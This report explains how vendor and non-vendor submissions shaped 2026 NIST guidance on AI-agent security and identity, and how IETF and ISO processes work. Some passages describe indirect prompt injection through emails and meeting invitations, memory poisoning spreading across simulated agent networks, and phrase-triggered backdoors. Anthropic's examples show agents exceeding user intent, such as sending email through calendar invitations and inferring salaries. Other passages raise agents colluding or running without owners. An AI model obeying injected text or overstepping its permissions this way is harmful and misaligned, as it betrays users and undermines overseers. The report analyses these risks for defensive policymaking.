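# How vendor submissions shape early technical standards for AI agents

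## What are standards for AI agents, and how do vendors take part in writing them?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, accounts or other software on someone's behalf. For example, a company might give an agent access to the staff calendar and shared files so that it can arrange meetings and draft the papers for them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, may study similar uses. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) listed managing calendars and writing policy documents first among the candidates in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, and noted that such an agent needs delegated access to several sources of data.

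That access raises awkward questions, all of which Booth and colleagues put to the public. One is whether the file server should record the employee who gave the order, the agent, or both when the agent opens a file. Permissions are harder to settle, because security engineers like to give a program only the access its job requires ("least privilege"), but an agent picks its own steps, so nobody can list in advance everything it will need. The agent may also combine two files that its user is allowed to see into an answer that the user is not allowed to see. If a salary list ends up in the wrong inbox, the company will want a log that the agent could not alter and that identifies the person who authorised the action. An outsider may also hide instructions in the text of a meeting invitation, hoping that the agent will follow them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection.

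A technical standard is a published, shared answer to questions of this sort. Sharing matters because the calendar, the file store and the agent may come from three different companies, and each has to recognise the credentials that the others issue. "Agent identity" is the usual name for the identifiers, credentials and permissions that other systems use to determine which agent is acting, and for whom.

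NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an agent more mechanically than the definition above does. Under its definition, an agent system has at least one generative AI model, plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools and leaves it some discretion in using them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA), uses almost the same wording but replaces "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence. The NIST centre behind both texts was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2026, and by October it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

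NIST started with a fairly narrow scope. In its January request, it asked only about agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, which excludes ordinary chatbots. Booth and colleagues focused on agents inside an enterprise, where the company has more control over the agent and the systems it touches, and left agents from untrusted outsiders for later.

### Guidelines, formal standards and de facto standards

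People call several different things "standards". One is a guideline, which is advice that a public body publishes and that nobody outside government is formally required to follow. Most of what NIST writes about agents is guidelines. In its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST plans to produce "voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standardization", so it expects industry to lead on the standards themselves.

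A formal standard is a specification that a standards body has approved under its own published rules. The two bodies that matter most here are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet protocols, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which publishes standards in almost every field. A de facto standard is a design that most of a market uses even though no standards body has approved it.

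In practice, these build on one another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, began inside a company, and the Linux Foundation now hosts it. Booth and colleagues listed it first among the standards NIST was considering for its project. MCP relies on OAuth, an IETF standard that lets a program act on a user's account without knowing the user's password. It follows OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft. A NIST guide could therefore recommend a company-designed protocol that depends on an unfinished IETF specification.

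### How voluntary guidance comes to bind

One NIST series, the Federal Information Processing Standards, is mandatory by law for federal computer systems outside national security once the Secretary of Commerce approves the standards (NIST, 2016). The agent guidance is not legally binding. The October document, for instance, offers ten "voluntary key practices".

In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, Scott Wallsten and Sarah Oh Lam (2026) of the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that once NIST publishes a voluntary standard, it is likely to become a requirement in practice through procurement, insurance and negligence law.

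The simplest route is procurement, in which a federal agency writes the guideline into a contract and a company that wants the contract complies. The company will often ship the same product to its other customers, since keeping two versions costs money. Insurers that cover losses from cyberattacks can put a published list of controls on their application forms, which is a cheap way to tell careful clients from careless ones. A client that cannot confirm that it has the controls pays more or goes without cover. Negligence law applies after something has gone wrong. If an agent leaks customers' records, the customers have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and their lawyer can compare the company's conduct with a NIST guideline. The court need not accept the guideline as the measure, and the company can argue that its other precautions were just as good, though most companies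 would rather avoid that argument.

Wallsten and Lam cite no lawsuit, contract or policy in which any of this has happened with agents, so for now it is a prediction, though a fairly safe one for procurement. In 2016 NIST wrote of federal agencies that have to use its guidelines as well as its mandatory standards, and its ciphers have been widely adopted outside government. The Data Encryption Standard, a federal standard of 1977, became an American national standard in 1981 and met a need in banking. Its successor, AES, was included in an ISO standard and in Wi-Fi, and version 1.2 of TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, required implementations to support it. Advice about when a human should approve an agent's action will probably not spread as easily, because a cipher is a component that other standards can include unchanged.

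A federal policy, Circular A-119, tells US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of writing their own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. A text that companies helped write at the IETF or ISO can therefore also become what the US government asks for, even if NIST drafted none of it.

This is why vendors take part in writing standards. A vendor here is a company that sells products or services that a standard will govern, such as agents, or that help others comply with it, such as tools for monitoring agents. A submission is anything a participant gives a standards body to work from, such as a comment, an answer to a list of questions, a draft, a design or code. What a submission can achieve depends heavily on which body receives it.

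### NIST: from questions to a final text

NIST often asks for public input before it has a draft, using a request for information (RFI), a public notice that poses questions. CAISI published an RFI on agent security on 8 January 2026, with answers due by 9 March. Anyone could answer through the federal comment website. NIST promised to post every relevant answer that arrived on time, "without change or redaction", in the docket, the public file that holds a notice and the comments on it. It said only that the answers "may inform" its evaluations and guidelines. Wallsten and Lam count over 80 substantive comments.

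NIST took comments on the concept paper on agent identity in parallel, from 5 February to 2 April, but under different rules. People sent comments by email, and NIST told them only that it might have to release their comments under the Freedom of Information Act, the law under which people request federal records. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to a conference listing, Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. By November NIST had released a summary of them. An outsider can read the RFI answers in the vendors' own words, but would naturally start with NIST's summary for the concept paper.

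Some input comes from meetings rather than written comments. When NIST launched its agent programme in February, it promised listening sessions on barriers to adoption in particular sectors (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). In May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants from government, industry and universities. The workshop report, announced in November in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), names updating NIST's incident response guidelines as a key area for future work. Remarks at such meetings can shape what NIST decides to write about, but they are much harder to trace than letters in a docket.

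NIST staff then write a draft, and NIST publishes it for comment. On 24 November 2026, for example, CAISSI asked for comments on the draft behind NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which concerns how to measure what AI adds to people's abilities. What happens to the comments is clearest for cryptography, because there NIST has written its promises down. It did so after a review that NIST announced in November 2013, when news reports had called its process into question. Under the resulting procedure of 2016:

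- the comment period typically runs from 30 to 90 days;
- NIST tracks and posts all comments on a draft and responds to them publicly;
- it gives a public reason for every substantive change, whether or not a comment prompted it;
- if the changes are extensive, it may hold another round.

NIST alone decides what goes into the final text. It commits to seeking a balance of interests and guarding against "undue or improper influence", but there is no vote, and a comment from a large company formally counts for no more than one from a student. The procedure covers only cryptography, so it does not require NIST to answer comments on an agent guideline, although NIST may choose to.

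A company's wording can enter a NIST document at two points. A response to a request for information (RFI) can supply the list of threats or the vocabulary that the drafters start from. A comment on a public draft can propose replacement wording for a particular sentence. In both cases, a NIST employee must decide whether to use the company's text, and readers can later compare the two texts if there is a public docket or posted comment.

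### Demonstrations with vendors' products

The concept paper came from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that works differently. It builds working examples in a laboratory from commercial products, then publishes a guide to what it built. According to NCCoE's *How We Work*, the centre first releases a draft project description for public comment. The final version sets out the problem and a draft architecture. The centre then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, listing the capabilities it seeks. Companies reply with a letter of interest that names the products and engineers they can offer.

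The NCCoE considers the letters in the order they arrive and judges them on technical fit. Each company it accepts signs a cooperative research agreement, supplies its product, and helps to install and configure it. The centre settles the final architecture during the build, and the vendors are available to fix anything that doesn't work together. The guide then describes the example in enough detail for another organisation to recreate it.

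Here a vendor contributes its product as well as text, and the product becomes part of the example that readers copy. NIST's disclaimer that naming a product implies no endorsement is fair, but the example can include only what vendors offer, and a small firm may not have engineers to spare for months of support.

US companies can also take part earlier, through the standing partnership programme described in NCCoE's *Collaborate with Us*. Partners give technical input, help identify new projects and may place guest researchers at the centre. They can therefore influence which problems the NCCoE takes up, before there is a project description for the public to comment on.

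The agent identity project was still early in this process in November 2026. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* listed its status as soliciting comments, with a draft project description to come. The NCCoE had dropped the fixed comment period and was releasing material and reviewing feedback on a rolling basis.

### The IETF: individuals, drafts and rough consensus

The IETF has no members, and its participants are individual engineers, not companies. A vendor's submission is therefore usually a draft with an employee's name on it. Anyone may post a draft at any time, and its file name includes the author's surname. Most participants have employers, which the IETF lists on its documents. Even its procedural guides list them. Adrian Farrel wrote one while at Juniper Networks, and Pete Resnick wrote another while at Qualcomm.

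A draft becomes official work when a working group adopts it. *Handling of Internet-Drafts by IETF Working Groups* (Farrel and Crocker, 2014) describes the usual steps. The group's chairs remind the draft's authors that the IETF now controls changes, check for patents that need to be disclosed, establish that the group supports adoption, and choose the editors. The draft then gets a new file name with "ietf" in it. Adoption does not mean that the group agrees with the content, and the group may rewrite any part of the draft from then on.

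How much a group rewrites a submitted draft depends partly on the kind of draft it receives. Farrel and Crocker describe a range from drafts that a group treats as a set of ideas to use or ignore, to drafts that it treats as technology already in wide use, where changes that break existing installations would be disruptive and unwelcome. If a vendor ships its technology before submitting it, the draft falls closer to the second kind, and the group has less room to change it. When drafts compete within one group, the chairs may ask their authors to merge them, though Farrel and Crocker warn that merging designs with different aims can produce something weaker than either.

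Being the editor of a draft is an advantage. The chairs alone choose the editors, and they may keep the original authors but don't have to. Farrel and Crocker concede that an editor can seem to have a good deal of authority over the text, because chairs often let editors proceed and assume that the group agrees. They call this efficient but warn that nobody may check whether the group really does agree. Small design teams can also draft text in private meetings, according to the July 2026 version of the IETF's draft of new working-group rules. The whole group can still reject or change what a team produces.

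IETF working groups decide by "rough consensus". They must address every objection but need not satisfy every objector, and they take no formal votes. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) gives the example of an engineer who objects that protocol X is clumsy and protocol Y more elegant. The others reply that they have plenty of code resembling X and that an untested Y might not work between different companies' products. If the chair judges that the group has really considered the objection, the chair may declare rough consensus for X even if the engineer still objects, though the engineer can appeal. The number of people on each side is supposed to matter little. Resnick argues that five people in favour and a hundred against might still be rough consensus, if the hundred have no unanswered technical point. A vendor should therefore gain nothing by sending forty employees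 to a meeting. But Resnick also admits that many IETF decisions had become hard to distinguish from majority votes.

Vendors have another advantage in this example, because "We already have the code" counts as a technical argument, and the companies with products are the ones that can make it.

Once the group considers a document ready, it goes to a panel of senior engineers, the Internet Engineering Steering Group. If the document is meant to become a standard, the whole IETF first gets two weeks to send final comments, a step known as last call. The panel can then accept the document, ask for changes or reject it. Approved documents become RFCs (short for Request for Comments, an old name for the series), though not every RFC is a standard. The drafts and each group's mailing list archive are public, so a patient reader can trace a sentence back to the person who proposed it.

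Some checks come before a group exists. *IETF Working Group Guidelines and Procedures* (Salz, Schinazi and Bradner, 2026), a later version of the same proposed rules, tells the IETF's managers to ask whether interest is broad enough that the group would not look like "the activity of a single vendor". They should also ask whether the plan is open work or an attempt to "bless" outside technology that IETF participants could hardly change. Both questions leave the managers plenty of room for judgement. The rules are not yet in force, and according to the charter in the IETF's *Process Document Consolidation (procon)*, the whole revision should bring only narrow updates to existing procedure.

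### ISO: countries comment and vote

Countries participate in ISO, each through one organisation called its national body, which votes on its behalf. The US national body is the American National Standards Institute. ISO does its AI work in a committee it runs jointly with the IEC, its electrical counterpart.

A company cannot comment or vote at ISO in its own name, so it joins a committee in its own country and tries to persuade the other companies, universities and agencies there to include its comment in the national position. NIST also works this way, through staff who sit on American committees that feed into ISO. A national body can also nominate a company's engineer as an expert in the ISO working group that writes the draft, where the engineer can propose text directly.

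National bodies first vote on whether to start the project. Experts then write a working draft, and the committee circulates later versions for comment until one is ready for a ballot of all the national bodies. To pass, the draft needs two-thirds of the votes from countries that take an active part in the committee, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. National bodies submit their comments in a standard table, where each row gives the clause, the objection, the proposed change and the committee's response. A company that has persuaded its national body can therefore put exact replacement wording before the committee and get a recorded reply.

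Few outsiders see that reply, because the comment tables mostly circulate inside the committees. ISO also sells the finished standard rather than publishing it for free. It keeps the most systematic record of these bodies, but the origins of its clauses are the hardest to trace.

Standards bodies also contribute to one another's work. Japan's national body on the ISO AI committee responded to NIST's RFI, and Wallsten and Lam list its response among the filings, along with Google's and Okta's.

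### Why ask vendors at all?

Vendors have the information that standards writers need. Attempts at indirect prompt injection on a deployed agent show up in the logs of the company that runs the agent or the company that guards it. Vendors also know which permissions customers grant, which controls people switch off because they get in the way, and what has broken recently. NIST does its own research, and its staff have demonstrated how an attacker can hijack an agent, but laboratory work reveals much less about what is common than about what is possible. In the RFI, NIST particularly addressed developers, deployers and security researchers, and asked for concrete examples from their experience.

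Vendor participation raises the fear of capture, in which an industry steers a rule or standard away from the public interest and towards its own. Information capture is a quieter form, in which a group controls a decision by supplying most of the technical material on which it rests. This needs no bribe or threat, because even entirely honest officials may have only one side's facts to weigh. NIST comes close to this point in its cryptography procedure, where it ties its ability to decide independently to having enough expertise, both on its own staff and outside. Another worry is that a standard can cause lock-in, even if nobody has behaved badly. Users then stay with a design because leaving it costs too much, even if a better one exists.

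Public requests for comment help guard against capture, because rivals and critics can read what each vendor wrote. But they can also leave out useful evidence. NIST would post every RFI answer unredacted, so it told respondents to omit confidential business information, which logs of real attacks on customers often contain. NIST's cryptography procedure partly addresses this problem. NIST works out with the commenter what it can disclose, and if restricted information affects a standard, it tries to publish a meaningful summary. The RFI on agents offered no such arrangement.

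## What did vendors ask NIST for in 2026?

CAISI grouped the questions in its January RFI under five headings. The first four covered threats to agents, practices that guard against them, ways to assess a particular agent, and ways to limit and monitor the environment it works in. The fifth covered most other topics, including research priorities and the role of government. NIST picked out nine sub-questions for respondents with little time, none from the fifth heading. Many companies answered questions under that heading anyway, since it was the natural place to say what they wanted from the government.

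Vendors' requests are in docket NIST-2025-0035. Wallsten and Lam link to the responses of about 70 organisations, roughly three-quarters of them companies or trade associations. The companies include AI developers such as Google and OpenAI, security firms such as CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorgan Chase and the weapons maker Lockheed Martin. Most of the rest are universities, think tanks and other non-profits, and one is a state regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency.

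Published counts of the responses differ widely. Wallsten and Lam count over 80, but include only comments they considered substantive. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, reports "over 500 detailed submissions". Documents in the docket are numbered in order, starting with the RFI itself, and the highest number on Wallsten and Lam's list is 535, for the software company Splunk. Zenity's total is therefore about right for all submissions, though probably not all of them were detailed. Wallsten and Lam's list is incomplete. It omits Mallah's *NIST RFI Response* (2026), thirteen pages from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, and *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* by Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026), seventeen pages from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank.

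### What most respondents agreed on

NIST published its own summary of the responses in May 2026 as report AI 800-5. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin et al., 2026) reports wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that worry about these threats is holding back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer guidance on implementation, help organisations share information, and promote standards. Peter Cihon, who co-wrote the report, was also the contact person for the RFI.

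Wallsten and Lam published theirs two weeks later and found much the same, with more detail about who wanted what. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one. Amazon and Microsoft both wanted supplements for agents, known as overlays or profiles, to documents such as SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. This suits established companies, which have often spent years matching their products to that catalogue. But the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre with no products of its own, asked for the same thing.

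Wallsten and Lam also found a consensus that indirect prompt injection is the leading threat and that nobody should rely on the model alone to resist it. Hayum and colleagues explain why with an experiment in which researchers attacked twelve published defences. The defences had stopped nearly all of the fixed set of attacks used in their original tests, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time.

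Perplexity, Elastic and CrowdStrike therefore want at least one "deterministic" layer outside the model, meaning ordinary code that applies a fixed rule. In an example from Hayum and colleagues, a user tells an agent to read Bob's email and reply that the user will be at the meeting. Hidden text in the email instructs the agent to send the reply to an attacker instead, with the user's calendar for the week. The agent has fixed its steps in advance, so the hidden text cannot add a new one. But the agent still has to find Bob's address in the email, and the hidden text causes it to pick the attacker's. A short piece of code can then block the message because the address isn't in the user's approved contacts, and hidden text cannot influence this check because the code does not interpret language.

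But someone has to write those rules, and Hayum and colleagues doubt that most users will bother. Rules also give little protection to free text. If an injection distorts a summary of Bob's email, there may be nothing in the summary that code could check, so a person has to read it.

Zenity also lists prompt injection first among four threats that "everyone agrees on". Zenity downloaded the comments with a script and used NotebookLM, a Google tool, to help find common themes, which is a fairly weak basis for a claim about everyone. Its finding is still broadly consistent with the other two summaries.

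### How requests line up with products

Explaining why the Digital Chamber, a trade association, had responded, Beaudet and Rufrano told its members that rules on agents' identity and authority "will shape the architecture" of products those members were already developing. Other respondents presumably had the same reason, and several made requests that are easy to connect to their business. In the table below, the first six requests are as Wallsten and Lam describe them, and the last comes from the response of Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models.

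| Respondent | What it sells | What it asked for or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Okta | Software that manages logins and permissions | "First-class digital identities" for agents |
| GoDaddy | Internet domain names | An "Agent Name Service" that ties an agent's identity to a domain name |
| Cognition | The coding tools Devin and Windsurf | Virtual machines, rather than containers, to isolate agents |
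| Cloudflare | Services that protect websites and filter their traffic | Cryptographic proof of permissions and of where data came from |
| Elastic | Software for searching and monitoring data | A security centre that learns how agents normally behave, isolates suspicious ones and undoes their actions |
| Docusign | Electronic signatures and contract software | Human checkpoints before consequential actions, such as a $1 million renewal |
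| Anthropic | AI models and agents | Government support for open, industry-led protocols such as MCP, which it developed |

The timing can also look suspicious, because SecurityBrief US reported that Okta planned to release its product line for agents on 30 April, seven weeks after the docket closed. The product registers agents as identities and can cut off their access, which is close to what Okta and other identity companies wanted NIST to recommend.

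None of this shows that the advice is bad. A company usually builds a product because it thinks the problem is real, and then learns more about that problem than almost anyone else. Okta might well have given the same advice if it had no product to release. Hayum and colleagues, who have no identity product, also asked CAISI to help develop open standards for verifying agents' identities.

Cognition's advice can be judged on its technical merits. Containers on the same machine share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so an agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to reach everything else on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. The advice is also only loosely connected to Cognition's product, since the company sells coding tools, not virtual machines.

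GoDaddy's proposal deserves more suspicion because it calls for one particular design as well as identifying a need. Many respondents with nothing to sell want agents to have verifiable identities, but there are several ways to provide them, and using domain names would bring customers to GoDaddy. NIST could reasonably conclude from the docket that the need is real and still ask for competing designs.

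The seven rows are hand-picked, which also makes the pattern look tidier than it is. Lockheed Martin, for instance, asked for a public database of AI vulnerabilities, which has no obvious connection to selling aircraft. A submitter's interest also need not be commercial. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a non-profit that maintains identity standards, called identity infrastructure a "critical and underexamined dimension" of agent security, in line with its work.

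### Anthropic's argument about harm without an attacker

Anthropic argued that NIST's documents cover outsiders who attack an AI system and people who deliberately misuse one, but have no category for an agent that causes harm even though nobody has compromised it and it stays within its permissions.

It gave three examples. In the first, a user tells an agent to delete the past month's emails "and all emails from a specific person". The agent deletes both sets, but the user meant only that person's emails from the past month. In the second, an agent without email access finds that it can send a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. In the third, an agent that is barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

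NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61, takes its definition of an incident from federal law. An incident must jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems "without lawful authority". The agent in the calendar example arguably had authority, because its user had given it access. The agent in the salary example read only documents it was allowed to read, so it breached no confidentiality in the technical sense. Anthropic added that all seven sample incidents in the guide begin with "an attacker".

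Anthropic says other NIST documents have similar limits. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning excludes failures caused by design flaws, and the guide to misuse excludes accidents. In April 2024, the first public draft of NIST's profile for generative AI did list misalignment among the risks, but NIST removed it from the final version three months later.

Anthropic somewhat overstates the gap, because NIST's RFI already listed uncompromised models that "pursue misaligned objectives" as one of three kinds of new risk, next to attacks and deliberately planted backdoors. But NIST defined the risk as a threat to confidentiality, availability or integrity, so the salary example would probably fall outside that definition. Wallsten and Lam report that Microsoft also found the existing definition of an incident a poor fit for an authorised agent that causes harm. The Box Commons, a much smaller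 respondent, went further in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026), which proposes "behavioral safety" as a security field of its own. The Box Commons builds credentialing infrastructure in this area, so large companies are not the only respondents whose requests match their products.

Anthropic made a fairly modest request of NIST. It asked for shared vocabulary and accepted that no definition could settle every case in advance. Its email example shows why, since the instruction as worded does seem to cover both sets of emails.

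An AI developer might benefit from a category of harm in which "nothing malfunctioned", because it could make it less clear who is to blame. But the category would also bring suspicion on the agent itself whenever something goes wrong, which a definition built around attackers avoids. The definitions have a gap whether or not the category would benefit developers.

### Anthropic's warning against fixing designs early

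Anthropic also warned that "overly prescriptive approaches risk locking in specific design patterns" before anyone knows which patterns work best. It was most worried about this happening to systems in which several agents work together, because companies are still trying very different designs. For example, nobody has settled which permissions an agent should inherit when another agent delegates a task to it.

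It divided an agent's security into four layers: the model, the tools it can use, the "harness" (the software that runs the model in a loop and handles its tool calls), and the environment, which limits what the agent can access. In its view, the harness and the environment largely determine how much damage a successful attack does. Yet it advised NIST to concentrate on definitions and measurement for the model layer, where methods carry over between products. It said that before standardising product features such as approval prompts, NIST would need a clear idea of the benefit and enough staff to keep up.

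Anthropic had data showing that experienced users of its coding agent let actions through automatically about twice as often as new users did, but also interrupted the agent more often. They had stopped approving each step and were watching for trouble instead. A standard that required approval of every step might therefore make users click through many approvals without providing much oversight. Only a company with many users could have supplied this evidence. Anthropic had less evidence about attacks, since the threats it described came from its own research and testing "rather than observed incidents".

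Anthropic was less cautious about protocols. It asked NIST to recognise that industry bodies such as the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that hosts MCP, can produce credible standards faster than formal bodies. It suggested that CAISI take observer or advisory roles in these industry bodies, partly because this would help keep the main agent standards under "American stewardship". It argued that influence is "harder to coordinate" in international processes.

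Government backing would make MCP harder to replace, which is in tension with the warning about fixing designs early. Anthropic's defence is that open protocols prevent lock-in, because AI companies then have to compete on their models rather than on the connections they control. That is a good argument against a proprietary protocol, but it does not show that MCP is the right open one.

Anthropic also wanted agents to identify themselves to websites, but feared that "infrastructure intermediaries" would use this to block agents or charge them by default. Developers who hid their agents would then do better than honest ones. Anthropic named no company, though Cloudflare is in this line of business. So two of the vendors in the table want verifiable agents but probably disagree about who should control those agents' access to websites. Such conflicts are useful to NIST because each side has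 a reason to point out what the other stands to gain.

### Trade associations and "voluntary" guidance

Wallsten and Lam found that trade associations mostly wanted voluntary, risk-based and non-prescriptive guidance. TechNet (2026), which represents technology executives, opposed "premature, overly prescriptive, or one-size-fits-all requirements".

TechNet wanted guidance that describes results and leaves companies to choose their methods, with stronger controls for agents that have more autonomy and more access. It also wanted CAISI to use texts that industry had already written, including the security principles of the Coalition for Secure AI, "as a basis for any guidance on agentic AI", which would give those texts official weight. NIST had only ever proposed voluntary guidelines for agents, but TechNet suggested that CAISI cite consensus standards in procurement guidance, which is one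 of the main ways voluntary guidance becomes hard to refuse.

TechNet's views on identity were close to Anthropic's. It warned against "pay to play" identity schemes, dependence on particular vendors, and "rent-seeking by infrastructural intermediaries". TechNet and Anthropic both raised competition directly, as did ACT, an association of app developers, which warned that guidance designed around the largest companies could shut out small ones. Wallsten and Lam write that only ACT did so, which isn't quite right. The overlap between TechNet and Anthropic is a reason to be careful with counts of how many respondents took a position, because a company can make a point in its own name and again through each association it belongs to.

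Guidance that lacks detail also has drawbacks. Nearly everyone supports keeping a "human in the loop", partly because the phrase commits them to little. In *CCC and CRA Response to Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the Computing Research Association asks NIST to turn the phrase into testable practices, at least for coding agents. NIST would specify who is accountable, where an agent's work needs approval, and the criteria for adequate human oversight.

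### What non-vendors asked for

Universities and think tanks described much the same threats as vendors and recommended many of the same controls. They differed more from vendors on what companies should be required to do.

Mallah called for mandatory reporting of incidents involving agents above a certain capability or scale. He argued that voluntary reporting would always leave gaps, because organisations have good reasons to keep quiet about their failures. Anthropic instead wanted NIST to encourage companies to share incident data. Mallah also wanted people "without a commercial interest in the system's deployment" to identify its risks, and wanted authorities to make clear that existing law holds developers and deployers liable for harm. He proposed a cap on how many agents an agent may create without human approval.

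Hayum and colleagues suggested that companies keep records of how agents behave, but not the content of the agents' work, for a minimum period, such as 30 days. Investigators need such records after an incident, but some AI companies promise business customers that they will store nothing, which has become a selling point. Their proposed guideline would be voluntary, with strict limits on who could see the records.

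The ten main points that Wallsten and Lam drew from the docket do not include mandatory reporting, independent assessment, liability or minimum retention. The docket has some 500 comments, so a few vendors may have raised some of them. Still, each would cost vendors money or lose them customers, so it is not surprising that these proposals came from respondents who would not bear those losses.

Non-vendors also paid more attention to large populations of agents with different owners. Anthropic discussed how one compromised agent could mislead others in the same system. Hayum and colleagues asked CAISI to study agents that secretly collude, failures that spread from one network to another, and agents that could eventually pay for their own hosting and run without an owner. They cite an experiment in which researchers planted a malicious input in the memory of one simulated agent in a network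 of a million. After about 30 rounds of conversations between random pairs, the input had spread to every agent. Hayum and colleagues acknowledge that real networks are less uniform.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concentrates on hostile states, which could hide a backdoor in an agent and trigger it with a phrase in a document. One of its examples is a public submission to a federal agency, so the attack could affect anyone who uses AI to read the docket.

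The most substantial new evidence was about reliability. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The researchers gave each model the same tasks five times, reworded the instructions, and introduced faults such as a tool that stopped responding. The agents often coped with the faults but failed when the wording changed. They also produced different results on identical runs, which the researchers illustrate with an airline's agent that approves a refund on three identical attempts and refuses it on two.

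This extends Anthropic's argument to agents that behave differently each time, even when they haven't been attacked or found a clever path their user didn't intend. Between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy on benchmarks rose steadily while overall reliability barely improved, and no developer did clearly better than the others. The researchers estimated that running critical infrastructure without supervision would take 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, and no agent that they knew of came close. The models they tested are now old, but the case for testing an agent several times before trusting it doesn't depend on those models' scores. Developers could have run the same tests on their own products, though they had little incentive to publish the results in a docket. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an association of leading AI developers,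 does concede that agents "remain challenging to evaluate" for safety and security vulnerabilities.

Mallah and Anthropic agreed that agents are changing faster than guidelines can, but drew different conclusions. Anthropic wanted NIST to avoid specifying designs. Mallah argued that guidelines based on today's agents will be out of date by the time they take effect, so NIST should tell organisations to treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone has verified them. The two positions can be combined, because NIST can recommend treating agents as untrusted at first without specifying how to build them.

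## Did those requests reach the guidance NIST published afterwards?

NIST's later texts contain some ideas that vendors had asked for. But most of those ideas were in NIST documents before the vendors wrote in, so it is much harder to show that the requests made a difference. The best candidate for vendor influence is a definition of an incident that NIST published in October 2026, seven months after Anthropic explained why the existing definition was too narrow.

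To trace a request, a reader has to compare it with what NIST published before and after. A match with the later text is weak evidence of influence if NIST had already written the same thing. The evidence is stronger if the request was unusual, or if NIST repeated an odd phrase or a specific number from it, since two people rarely come up with those independently. If forty companies asked for the same sentence, NIST may have listened to all of them without any one company having made the difference. Sometimes the vendor and NIST are also both reacting to the same news.

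### Agent identity

NIST's starting point is the concept paper of 5 February, written before anyone could comment on it. Booth and colleagues already wanted software to "distinguish between agent and human identities" and to link each agent to a particular user. Besides MCP and OAuth, they listed four standards that the project might use:

- OpenID Connect, which builds on OAuth to confirm who a user is;
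- SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs;
- SCIM, which creates, updates and removes accounts across different systems;
- Next Generation Access Control, which stores access rules as a graph of users, objects and policies.

They also planned to apply NIST's guidelines on digital identity, on protecting access tokens (the digital passes a program shows to get into an account), and on zero trust, an approach that checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens, apparently the same ones. These are the closest to finished guidance on this subject, but the February paper had already cited them, so comments about agents can have changed their details at most.

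Replies to the concept paper were emailed, so outsiders can easily read only those that respondents chose to publish. SpruceID (2026), which makes software for digital credentials, posted its April response online on a page marked "Proprietary and Confidential". *NIST and AI agents* (DePriest, Wang and Malnick, 2026) described the response of 1Password, a company best known for its password manager. Companies that publicize their responses may not be typical of all respondents.

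NIST's next public step was *Back to the Future*, a 27 August blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, who had co-written the concept paper. They discuss common bad habits, such as sharing one's password with an agent, and point to standards that could replace them. They credit "public comments" on the concept paper and "extensive engagement with stakeholders" for the choice of topics, but name no commenter. The table compares four vendor requests with what NIST wrote before and after. Okta submitted its request to CAISI's docket, and the other three were replies to the concept paper.

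| Request | Concept paper, February | Blog post, August |
|---|---|---|
| Okta: "first-class digital identities" for agents | Aims to tell agents from humans and link them to users | Wants agents treated as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers and credentials |
| 1Password: make zero trust compulsory | Plans to apply the zero trust guidelines | Notes that zero trust is spreading, but sets no requirement |
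| SpruceID: levels of assurance for agents, modelled on NIST's levels for people | Plans to apply the guidelines that contain the levels for people | Does not mention them |
| SpruceID: test OAuth against verifiable credentials | Lists OAuth but not verifiable credentials | Recommends OAuth and does not mention verifiable credentials |

Both texts use the term "first-class", but this is weak evidence that Okta's request had an influence, because programmers have long used the term for anything a system treats as a full member. Okta also sent its request to a different consultation from the one that Fisher and Galluzzo credit. They describe the idea as one that companies and identity vendors already agree on, and say that many vendors are building products around it. Okta may have influenced them as much by selling such a product as by submitting its request.

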